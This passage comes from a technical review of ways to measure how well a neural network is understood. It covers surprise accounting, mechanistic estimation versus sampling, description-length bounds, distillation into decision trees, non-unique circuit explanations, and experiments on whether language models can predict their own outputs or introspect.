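The scores also depend on how many bits each observation is counted as using. ARC counts 1 bit for saying that a gate is OR, which assumes that it could only have been AND or OR. Specifying one of the 16 possible two-input gates would take 4 bits. Gross suggests using a single bit to say that the whole circuit contains only AND and OR gates. He adds that any general version needs a coding scheme, which amounts to an assumption about how likely each possibility was before any observations were made.

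### When a lookup table is the best explanation

ARC says that, under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised some facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

Suppose someone replaces the answer to each of the 12,769 sums with a random number from 0 to 112 and trains a network until it reproduces them all. No rule connects these answers, so no explanation of them is likely to be much shorter than the 87,000-bit table. For ordinary modular addition, a table of the same length is a poor explanation because the rule needs only 464 bits. Whether a table is a good explanation therefore depends on whether a shorter one exists, which a researcher who has only the table may not know.

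Much of what a language model knows is probably like this. People, too, can only list Lillicrap and Kording's facts about clowns and balloons. But the table explains only which answers the network gives. The method the network uses to store and retrieve them may well have a short description.

ARC also uses the total to decide when an explanation is complete. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, which is about very small trained networks, an explanation counts as a full understanding if it has no more bits of surprise than the training process used to select the network. An explanation with more surprise than that must include coincidences that a better one would account for. The size of the weights sets an upper limit on the number of bits training used.

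### Estimating a network's behaviour better than sampling does

ARC has since concentrated on a more practical test, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

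Sampling is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. If researchers can see from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating those probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas finding a catastrophic output directly would take about 10¹⁸.

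ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that the tested inputs are typical. For example, suppose a network has about a million possible inputs and its known structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate adjusts only for the hundred tested inputs and gives about 0.0001. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the mechanistic estimator can't give the right answer until it has that explanation.

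ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every type of network there should be an estimator G that works for any setting of the weights, as long as it receives a suitable explanation. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. In about the time that N runs of the network would take, the estimator has to achieve

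average over c of (G(c) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

M is the network, and its input has two parts, c and x. The left side is the estimator's squared error and the right side is the error of sampling. ARC's first version had only x, so the "explanation" could have been just the average, which the estimator could have output. The final version prevents this by adding c. The explanation has to be ready before anyone picks c at random, and c usually has too many possible values for the explanation to include an answer for each.

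ARC argues for the principle but has no proof of it. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs seems as if it should output TRUE half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something about the circuit must cause it.

One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same input. A smaller example is (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because the brackets share x₂ and only three inputs have to be TRUE. If an explanation includes the shared input, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

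Another possibility is that only the first 10 inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give TRUE. The explanation then only has to identify those 10 inputs, and the estimator can check every combination. In both cases, the estimator does at least as well as sampling.

This test does not require a person to understand the explanation. ARC writes that the explanation "could be as large as the neural net itself" and just as hard for people to read, because an algorithm will use it. The test measures what a computer can work out from a description of the network, so it does not directly address any of the three questions about who understands. A summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

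Compression may still matter, because ARC suspects that any structure that makes an estimate inaccurate would also allow a shorter description of the network. If so, researchers could compress the network until no structure remained and treat what was left as random. ARC later wrote in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that this probably doesn't work quite as stated. A network might first scramble its own weights irreversibly, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result.

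The same 2026 post reports ARC's main success so far, on untrained networks with random weights. ARC's algorithm tracks summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, and works out how each layer changes them, without ever running the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about ten million. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run, because ARC hadn't optimised the code for real hardware.

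Random networks are an easy case for this purpose because they have learned nothing that needs explaining. The method relies on the weights being random, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks in general. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for random networks. The conjecture is much broader. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

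### Compositional description length

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also takes the human reader into account, and again uses the two-part code to measure simplicity. It treats a network as a diagram in which boxes are components that do calculations and wires carry numbers between them. An interpretation explains every box in human terms, and these explanations have to combine, along the same wires, into a correct explanation of the whole network.

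In their version of the two-part code, the first part is the complexity of the explanation and the second is the information needed to correct it. They set a limit on the error and then look for the simplest explanation within it, instead of minimising the total. This is possible because researchers can see the whole network and the data has no noise. The limit applies to each component separately, so a reader must be able to reconstruct what each component does from its explanation. The add-and-subtract rule fails this test because it doesn't describe any component of the adding network.

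The complexity of an explanation depends on the reader, so Gauderis and colleagues replace it with something they can calculate more easily. They define the compositional description length of a network M with an interpretation I as

L(M, I) = L(wiring) + sum of L(component) + L(translation into human terms)

The first two terms make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the network. The third is the interpretation complexity, which measures how much it takes to connect what the components do with ideas the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum is never less than the length of the shortest version of the explanation, so reducing the sum lowers the upper bound on that length.

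They illustrate the first two terms with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Described as a single box with 256 weights and two wires, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Divided into an animal part and a colour part that share some intermediate results, it takes 1,824. Removing an unnecessary connection from the shared results to the colour part eliminates one wire (16 bits) and eight weights (64 bits), which leaves 1,744 bits and makes it clear that the classifier works out colour separately from animal.

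A shorter network can still be harder to understand. If the new components in that last step had taken more than 80 extra bits to translate into human terms, the explanation would have become worse. Gauderis and colleagues call the requirement to stay within this limit the parsimony criterion. They show that compression always satisfies it if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to networks that are easier to interpret. That result is correct, but using it requires already knowing which networks people find easier, which is the hard part. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring properties such as few connections, but report no tests on human readers.

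They also acknowledge a problem with measuring complexity in bits at all, since standard complexity "assumes unbounded computational capacity, poorly modelling humans". A reader with unlimited computing power could immediately work out every consequence of a short program, but a person can't, so a person can learn very little from reading a zip file or a training script even when it is short. They mention epiplexity as a possible replacement. Finzi and colleagues proposed it in 2026 to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

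### How the exact copy scores

The table applies the yardsticks to an exact copy of the adding network. The data are its answers to all 12,769 sums.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Score of the exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bits, two-part code | Length of the model plus corrections | 7.3 million, against 87,000 for a plain list of the answers |
| Bits, surprise accounting | Coincidences in the explanation plus what it leaves unexplained | 87,000, the same as no explanation |
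| Checking time | Computation needed to confirm what the network does | 12,769 runs, the same as brute force |
| Estimation error for a given amount of computation | Squared error of an estimated average | The same as sampling, since its owner can only run it |
| Human effort | Work a person must do to follow the explanation | No agreed unit; the reader faces all 227,000 weights |

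## What theorems show about finding a simpler equivalent

The yardsticks can score a description only once someone has it, and a person who has only a copy of a network must still find something simpler with the same outputs. Theorems give conditions under which this search is feasible, and they also limit what we can conclude if it succeeds.

### Extracting a decision tree from a network

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) defines successful distillation mathematically. He uses "distillation" more broadly than Hinton and colleagues do, to mean any procedure that replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it.

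The procedure receives the original model f, including its weights, and some inputs drawn at random from the distribution of inputs that matter. It has to return a model g from a family chosen in advance, such as small decision trees. Its error is the probability that the two models disagree on a new input from the same distribution:

error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

Distillation succeeds if this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the starting family and every distribution of inputs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, the procedure must have at least a 95% chance of returning a g that agrees with f on at least 99% of inputs. This definition measures only fidelity, not how g works.

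The problem is trivial if the starting and target families are the same, because the procedure can return f itself. The only simplicity requirement is therefore the researcher's choice of target family.

The definition adapts Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, in which a learner sees only sample inputs and their correct outputs. Anyone with f can work out those outputs by running it, so distilling a model is never harder than learning from its outputs, and it can be far easier. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its output depends on only five of them. Computer scientists conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes at least roughly 100⁵ steps, or 10 billion. But someone who can run the network can start with two settings of the inputs that give different outputs, repeatedly halve the number of inputs on which they differ while keeping the outputs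 different, and find one of the five in about seven runs.

Decision trees are harder to extract. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Boix-Adserà cites a proof that the problem remains NP-hard even when the network can be run on any input. His method avoids this difficulty by using information from inside the network.

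It relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the network's internal units produce on input x. Each path down from the top of a tree corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "input 3 is yes and input 7 is no". The assumption is that every such path has a fixed list of coefficients w for which

w · φ(x) = 1 if x meets all the conditions, and 0 otherwise

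The coefficients also have to be fairly small. The method can then build up the paths one condition at a time. It starts with single conditions, tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activity reproduces each one, and discards those that fail. It then adds another condition to each of those that pass and tests again. Boix-Adserà proves that small coefficients can represent only a limited number of these combinations, so the list stays short. Finally, the method assembles the remaining combinations into the tree that best matches the network's outputs.

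The running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the tree. It also grows exponentially with the tree's depth, unless all inputs are equally likely.

Boix-Adserà tried this on networks he had trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs. For trees five conditions deep, there are about 2.5 billion possible combinations of conditions. His program tested about 540,000 of them, and its trees matched four of the five networks on essentially every input and the fifth on 97%. When he allowed only about 8,000 tests, agreement fell to between 69% and 81%.

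A small tree was certain to exist in these experiments. Boix-Adserà doesn't expect arbitrary networks to have a useful simple equivalent, and the adding network has no small tree. Changing any one binary digit of the two numbers changes the answer, so a tree that tested those digits would be a lookup table with a separate end point for each of the 12,769 sums.

Boix-Adserà also suggests comparing models' interpretability through distillation. If people can efficiently convert every model in one family into a model in another, he would count the first family as at least as interpretable as the second. A network that contains a small tree would then be as interpretable as the tree. That is reasonable if "interpretable" means that a person could come to understand the network, but nobody understands it any better until someone extracts the tree. Even then, the tree might not reflect how the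 network computes its outputs. If a weighted sum of the network's activity reproduces one of the tree's conditions, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it.

### What a short description proves

If a short model fits its training examples, a well-known theorem limits how many mistakes the model can make on new inputs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof.

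If a model is chosen before anyone has seen the data and is then tested on m independent examples, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality.

Training breaks the condition that the model was chosen first. With enough models to choose from, one of them will fit the examples by luck. The proof therefore has to cover every possible model at once. It sets a total probability of failure, δ, and divides it among the models, giving 2⁻ᴸδ to a model whose description is L bits long. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives

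true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the examples by luck. There are so many long descriptions that a good fit by one of them is weak evidence.

In a numerical example, 3,830 of the 12,769 sums are chosen at random and δ is 1%. All three predictors below get every chosen sum right.

| Predictor | Length in bits | Limit on its error over all 12,769 sums |
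|---|---|---|
| Add, then subtract 113 if needed | 464 | 21% |
| List of the 3,830 answers | 26,000 | 154% |
| Copy of the adding network | 7.3 million | about 2,600% |

No error rate can exceed 100%, so the second and third limits are useless, or "vacuous". A vacuous limit is appropriate for the list, which can do no better than chance on the other sums, but the network gets nearly all of them right. The network's regularity doesn't shorten a plain list of its weights, so a vacuous limit is not evidence that a network has merely memorised.

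The theorem has two conditions. New inputs must come from the same distribution as the examples. The description language must also be fixed before anyone sees the examples, because otherwise someone could pick a model that happened to fit them and give it a one-bit name.

### Bounds for language models

Language models have far too many weights to apply the theorem directly. The words in a document also aren't independent, so Lotfi and colleagues had to count each document as a single example, which leaves far fewer examples than weights. To shorten the model's description, they started from random weights that a seed can recreate, trained only a much smaller set of numbers that determine how those weights change, and rounded these numbers coarsely.

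They applied this to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model design. The theorem guarantees that the compressed model picks the wrong next token (a word or piece of a word) at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. It also guarantees that encoding text using the model's predictions takes at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing.

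These were the first non-vacuous limits for a language model, but they applied to a model that compression had damaged too badly to be useful. It often produced ungrammatical text, and on text withheld from training it needed 10.5 bits per token, while an ordinary GPT-2 needed 4.4. The limit for the ordinary model was 70.8 bits, which is vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues found better limits in bits per token for models with up to 849 million weights, and argue that this refutes the claim that larger models are just better at repeating their training text. But the improvement was less than 0.2 bits, and the limits on wrong tokens barely changed.

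Later work gets far more data points by counting every token as one. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) then proved a tighter bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight, and weights rounded to 3 bits each. The gap between training loss and expected loss is then at most about 2.6 bits per token. With a typical training loss of 2.9 bits, the expected loss is at most about 5.5 bits per token, well below the 15.6 of random guessing.

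This guarantee covers only what would happen if each next token were drawn again after the same preceding text, so it doesn't extend to new documents. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two cases still needs to be worked out.

They also estimate how much information a model takes in during training. The estimate uses an imagined sender and receiver who start with the same untrained model and training program. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, both train their copies on it, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the text and an identical trained model. This takes more bits than encoding the text with the finished model would, and the difference is an estimate of the most information the model can contain.

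In the Pythia family of models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with ten times as many weights contained only about three times as much information. Bigger models are therefore more compressible for their size, and the theoretical limit on their error should keep improving. For the models tested, rounding the weights still gave a shorter description, but Finzi and colleagues expect that to change above 20 billion weights. They say their argument doesn't explain why models contain so little information.

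### Regularity of an unknown kind

The formula uses only the length of the description, the training error and the number of examples. If all three are equal, a model that recognises objects by shape gets the same guarantee as one that recognises them by background. The chest X-ray networks that relied on left and right markers could also have had a valid guarantee, because it would have covered only images from the original sources.

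Lotfi and colleagues illustrated the same point by shuffling the tokens in each training sequence, so the model could learn which words occur together but nothing about their order. The limits got worse, and the limit for the single most likely token became vacuous, but the limit in bits per token was still better than guessing. Someone who saw only that last limit would know that the model had found some regularity in text, but not that it had learned nothing about word order.

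Description length also ignores computing time. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has a short description, but the output looks like noise to anyone who lacks the time to find the program. Epiplexity accounts for the observer's limited computing power, so it is closer to what a person studying a network faces. But it measures only how much structure an observer extracts, so two observers could extract equal amounts and learn different things.

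### Thousands of explanations for one network

To find out which regularity a network uses, researchers propose an explanation of its internal computation and test it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation would pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

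They first checked whether each candidate circuit still computed XOR after everything outside it was removed, and 85 did. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the unit's activity. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One candidate combines two intermediate results:

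XOR = (A OR B) AND (A NAND B)

NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The other candidate checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A".

Their test is called an interchange intervention. If both inputs are 1, OR gives 1 and NAND gives 0, so the algorithm outputs 0. The researcher then replaces the NAND result with the 1 it gives in a run where both inputs are 0. The algorithm now outputs 1, although neither pair of inputs would normally produce that. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, overwriting the units that supposedly hold the NAND result with their activity from the other run. An explanation passes if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap.

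This test is much more demanding than comparing outputs, but both algorithms passed. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network perfectly.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and none of the networks had exactly one explanation.

XOR is an extreme case because an explanation has to account for only four combinations of inputs. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who believes this has to show why.

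Choosing the simplest explanation would reduce the number of candidates, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity wasn't enough to single one out in their experiments. They also question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one extra unit. One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter for predicting or controlling the network, since any explanation that passes the relevant tests will do. But it matters to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

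### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

An explanation of this kind needs a map that specifies which internal activity corresponds to each step of the algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which work with weighted sums of the activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without that restriction. They make five assumptions:

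- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units to give every step of the algorithm a place, in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

They prove that for any algorithm that solves the task, a map then exists under which the algorithm passes every interchange intervention that uses values from real inputs.

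The assumptions suggest why, since they include that different inputs produce different activity in each layer. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input from the activity and itself carry out the steps that the explanation attributes to the network. After a swap, the map can choose activity that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. For instance, if the adding network meets the assumptions, some map makes the add-and-subtract rule pass every test, although Nanda and colleagues found that such networks work with angles.

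The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used sentences such as "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave a ticket to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, a flexible map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including the start, when the weights were random and the model couldn't do the task. The model began to get the names right only after about 3,000 training steps.

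The match held for new sentences with familiar names but failed for names the map hadn't been trained on. Testing on withheld cases can therefore reveal a map that has memorised its answers, much as it can reveal a lookup table, but only if those cases differ from the training cases in the right way.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their match with the algorithm improved roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think linear maps are the right ones, but say they can't justify this formally. Other researchers have found information that networks encode nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. A strict limit on the map can therefore hide a real mechanism, but with no limit the test is uninformative, because every algorithm for the task passes.

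Some limit on the map's complexity is therefore necessary, including in Boix-Adserà's method. If that method accepted any function of the network's activity instead of a weighted sum with small coefficients, every combination of conditions could pass, and the search would again have billions of candidates.

The two-part code suggests setting the limit by counting the map's length as part of the explanation. In an untrained network, the map has to contain the algorithm, so mentioning the network saves no bits. By the end of training, though, maps with only one or two layers matched the 410-million-weight model perfectly. The simpler the map can be, the stronger the evidence would then be that the network runs the algorithm.

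But nobody has agreed on how to balance the map's simplicity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same argument arose over probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activity. Researchers proposed several solutions, including description length, but never settled on one.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

Even with an agreed measure of length, there is no general way to find the shortest description. The length of that description is called Kolmogorov complexity, and as Lotfi and colleagues note, it can't be computed.

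The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description is longer than some threshold, such as a billion bits. The second program consists of the first plus a few extra lines, so the threshold can be set far above its length. The second program would then be a description of the string that is shorter than its shortest description, which is impossible.

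Researchers can show that a short description exists by writing one down, but they have no general way to prove that it is the shortest. A claim that a lookup table is the best explanation of what a network has memorised is therefore usually provisional.

Limiting the running time makes the problem computable, because someone could run every program up to a given length and stop each one when its time was up. But about 10¹³⁹ bit strings are shorter than the 464-bit rule for addition modulo 113, so this search is impractical even for that rule.

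## Experiments in which networks predict their own outputs

There is no general way to find a network's shortest description, but a language model can answer questions about itself. A researcher can ask it to predict what it would output on some other input, without running it on that input. A model that is good at such self-prediction may seem to understand itself.

But a model can predict itself without any simpler account of how it works. Suppose someone asks whether the adding network's answer to 55 + 71 is odd or even. Anyone with an exact copy can run it, see 13 and reply "odd". A language model may be able to do something similar internally. Its earlier layers could compute the answer it would have given, and its later layers could compute the property in question. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) call this self-simulation in *Looking Inward*. In their example, a model is asked what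 the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. The middle layers might compute "Fuji" and the later ones extract the "u".

Self-simulation takes as much computation as producing the answer, plus a little more to extract the property, so it compresses nothing. A person who hears "u" learns one fact about one output, which they could have learned by running the model. So even perfect self-prediction would be no better evidence of understanding than the copy's perfect predictions, unless something ruled out self-simulation.

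### Predicting a model from inside and outside

Binder and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. They compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour.

The researchers first collected a model's answers to prompts that call for short replies, such as finishing a sentence from Wikipedia, naming the next country in a list or choosing between two business decisions. They then asked the model about its hypothetical answers, such as what the second character would be, whether the number would be even, or whether it would have picked the option that makes more money. They didn't ask for the whole answer, because a model could get that right by ignoring the hypothetical question and responding to the prompt inside it.

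They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on about 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers. The test used the same properties but six new kinds of prompt, including lists of animals and multiple-choice exam questions. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about its own outputs 32.6% of the time, which is about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Fine-tuning raised this to 49.4%.

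For the comparison, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned an outside model on the same number of questions about the target model's answers. If a model learned about its own behaviour only from these examples, the outsider should have done just as well. It usually did much worse:

| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers of Llama 3.1 70B (from Meta) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
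| Short answers of GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Short answers of GPT-4 | 49.6% | 36.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether Llama changes its answer after "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own outputs better than the other did, so a difference in capability can't explain the advantage. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because when Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 was an exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

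The models' self-predictions also partly reflected the probabilities of their less likely answers. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character with 70% probability and "e" with 30%. The fine-tuning examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no information about these percentages. Yet on the animal prompts, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. On some other properties, self-prediction training gave Llama no clear advantage.

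### When the model's behaviour changes

If the self-predictions came from memorised facts, they would become outdated when the model's behaviour changed. To test this, Binder and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself, using 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This further training included no questions asking the model to predict its own answers. On the test prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

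Self-simulation would explain this, since the same altered weights would produce both the new answer and the prediction of it. But the predictions were still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. With more than 1,000 samples from Claude, models began to lose the ability to predict their own answers.

Self-prediction also failed on longer outputs. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a reply would be. A language model writes one token at a time and runs through all its layers for each one, so it probably can't simulate a whole story before giving a one-word answer. This failure is further evidence for self-simulation, although Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to confirm it.

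A compact self-description would be especially useful for predicting long outputs. Someone who knows that a friend is easily pleased can predict that the friend will like a film without imagining the whole review. The models apparently lacked such a description of themselves or couldn't use it.

The "Are you sure?" result also fits this explanation. GPT-4o learned to predict when Llama would give in, and its predictions were at least as good as Llama's own. It had no access to Llama's weights, so it must have relied on regularities in the examples. What it learned is closer to a simplified account of Llama than anything Llama needed to predict the second characters of its own outputs.

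Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would output can run it. The training also did not improve more general self-knowledge. On a set of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o clearly improved only at predicting its own tokens, a task close to the one it had trained on. Its score there rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

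### Is the advantage just similarity?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model could predict its own outputs better than another model can just because it resembles itself more than the other model does. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer test would compare how well a model predicts itself with how well a nearly identical model predicts it.

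Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some were twins that differed only in the random seed used to start their training. The researchers measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

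Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, researchers ask the model which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable, and compare the probabilities of its possible replies. If models have privileged access, model A's prompted answers should match A's probabilities better than they match those of A's twin.

On the 294 pairs that produced enough disagreement to be informative, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. More similar models matched each other better, but once Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' direct measurements were, models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. If anything, the match within a model was slightly lower than expected from similarity.

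A second experiment used the easier question of which of two words better continues a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, so models couldn't agree merely because they all knew the right answer. Again, there was no extra advantage.

These results are consistent with those of Binder and colleagues, who also found little evidence of introspection before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and they accept that larger or closed models might do better. They criticize Binder and colleagues' comparison because none of the models used to predict another model was a near twin of it.

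If models predict their own answers by simulating themselves, a model with nearly the same weights as Llama could do the same after fine-tuning on questions about Llama. It would simulate its own answer and report the requested property. Provided the two models usually gave the same answers, it would be right about Llama nearly as often as Llama was, and an exact copy would be right just as often. The advantage that Binder and colleagues measured would then come from having the same weights as the model being predicted, or nearly the same ones, and would not require any ability to examine them.

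### Guessing the temperature

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of self-report, in which a language model reports its own temperature. This setting, also used in distillation, controls how randomly the model picks each word. Comşa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection if the temperature had helped to cause it.

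Song and colleagues object that a model might report its sampling temperature correctly without introspection, by judging how odd its own sentence looks, much as a person can report a fever by reading a thermometer. To test this, they asked four models from OpenAI and Google for "factual" sentences, "crazy" sentences or just sentences, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second study, the models judged the temperature no better than chance, and did no better on their own sentences than other models given the same prompt and sentence.

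The paper proposes a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models. That is reasonable if the outsider has only behavioural data. But an outsider with the weights could run Llama on the original prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama for a self-prediction. The outsider would be right practically every time, while Llama's self-predictions were right 48.5% of the time.

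### Self-knowledge and introspection

Some accurate statements about oneself don't involve introspection at all. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because its training data said so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, sets out four requirements that separate introspection from this kind of self-modelling:

- The description of the internal state is accurate.
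- It would change if the state changed.
- The state influences it internally, so that the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- It comes from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and isn't just an urge to say "love".

Binder and colleagues' results give some support for the first three, since fine-tuned models predicted answers they had not written out, and the predictions partly followed changes in the models' behaviour. The results don't establish the last.

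Lindsey's own experiments test whether models notice a concept injected into their internal activity, not whether they can predict their outputs. He records a model's activity on a prompt written in capitals, subtracts its activity on a control prompt, and adds the difference to the model's activity while it answers a question about whether it notices an injected thought. When he chose a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. Lindsey says that the models still usually fail, and that he has only indirect evidence for his last requirement.

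Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question even that evidence. In Lindsey's tests, every injection also made the model's internal state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had altered its activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activity. They couldn't test Lindsey's models, but four openly available models often reported these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

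They also re-examined studies in which models predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. In one, the labels measured whether a model relied more on a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or on a false statement in the prompt. Depending on the type of label, Llama 3 70B predicted the label correctly 46% or 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% or 55% of the time. The task therefore didn't require access to the model's later activity.

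Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have privileged access, but point out that self-simulation would be enough to provide it. They reserve "introspection" for cases where a model also represents its own states, much as some computer programs can obtain a description of their own variables as well as use them. Accurate reports can't establish that a model does this, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity passed a threshold might be right every time.

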